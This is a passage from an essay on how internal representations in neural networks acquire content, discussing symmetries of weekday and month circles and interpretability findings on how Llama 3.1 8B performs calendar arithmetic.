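Geiger and colleagues suggest that an internal state takes its content from its causal role, provided the inputs and outputs already have contents. If the word "Monday" means Monday and reliably produces the point at 0 degrees, many of the rival assignments disappear at once:

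| Relations in the target | Assignments | After fixing Monday (0) | After fixing Tuesday (1) as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Next day | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition modulo 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Addition and multiplication | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing 0 doesn't help with addition, because every automorphism already leaves it in place. Some pairs of points also help less than others. The neighbour relations among the twelve months allow 24 assignments, and fixing January leaves two. Fixing July as well still leaves two, because July is directly opposite January and stays in place when the other months switch sides. Fixing any other month instead of July leaves only one.

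In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word vectors. These statistics alone would leave all 24 assignments open. But the circle remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season. Those words probably also help to distinguish the months, since writers are likely to mention snow more often with January than with July, at least in the northern hemisphere.

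A model's method can also single out a starting point that the circle lacks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B has circles for days and months but doesn't add by rotating them. Asked for six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied this intermediate result into a prompt for ordinary addition, the model usually wrote 14 and sometimes 114. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the count went past December. Engels and colleagues had called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but at least in this model, the circles seem to store the day or month while another mechanism does the addition.

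The model's numbering of the weekdays is less clear. When Feucht and colleagues copied results between weekday questions and ordinary addition, the outcomes fitted best if Monday was 5 rather than 1. Another of their experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. But if Monday is 5, then two days later is 7, and the model answers correctly as long as later layers convert 7 to Wednesday. Numbering Monday as 5 would therefore be no reason to think that the model wrongly represents Monday as Friday.

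All this assumes that the words have definite meanings. A sceptic can deny that by shifting the words along with the points. For weekdays, we can reply with a causal theory of meaning, since people's use of "Monday" depends partly on which day it is. The network that adds modulo 113 has no such link to the numbers. Its symbols stand for particular numbers only because the researchers wrote down a key, and multiplying every entry in that key by 3 gives another key that fits the network equally well.
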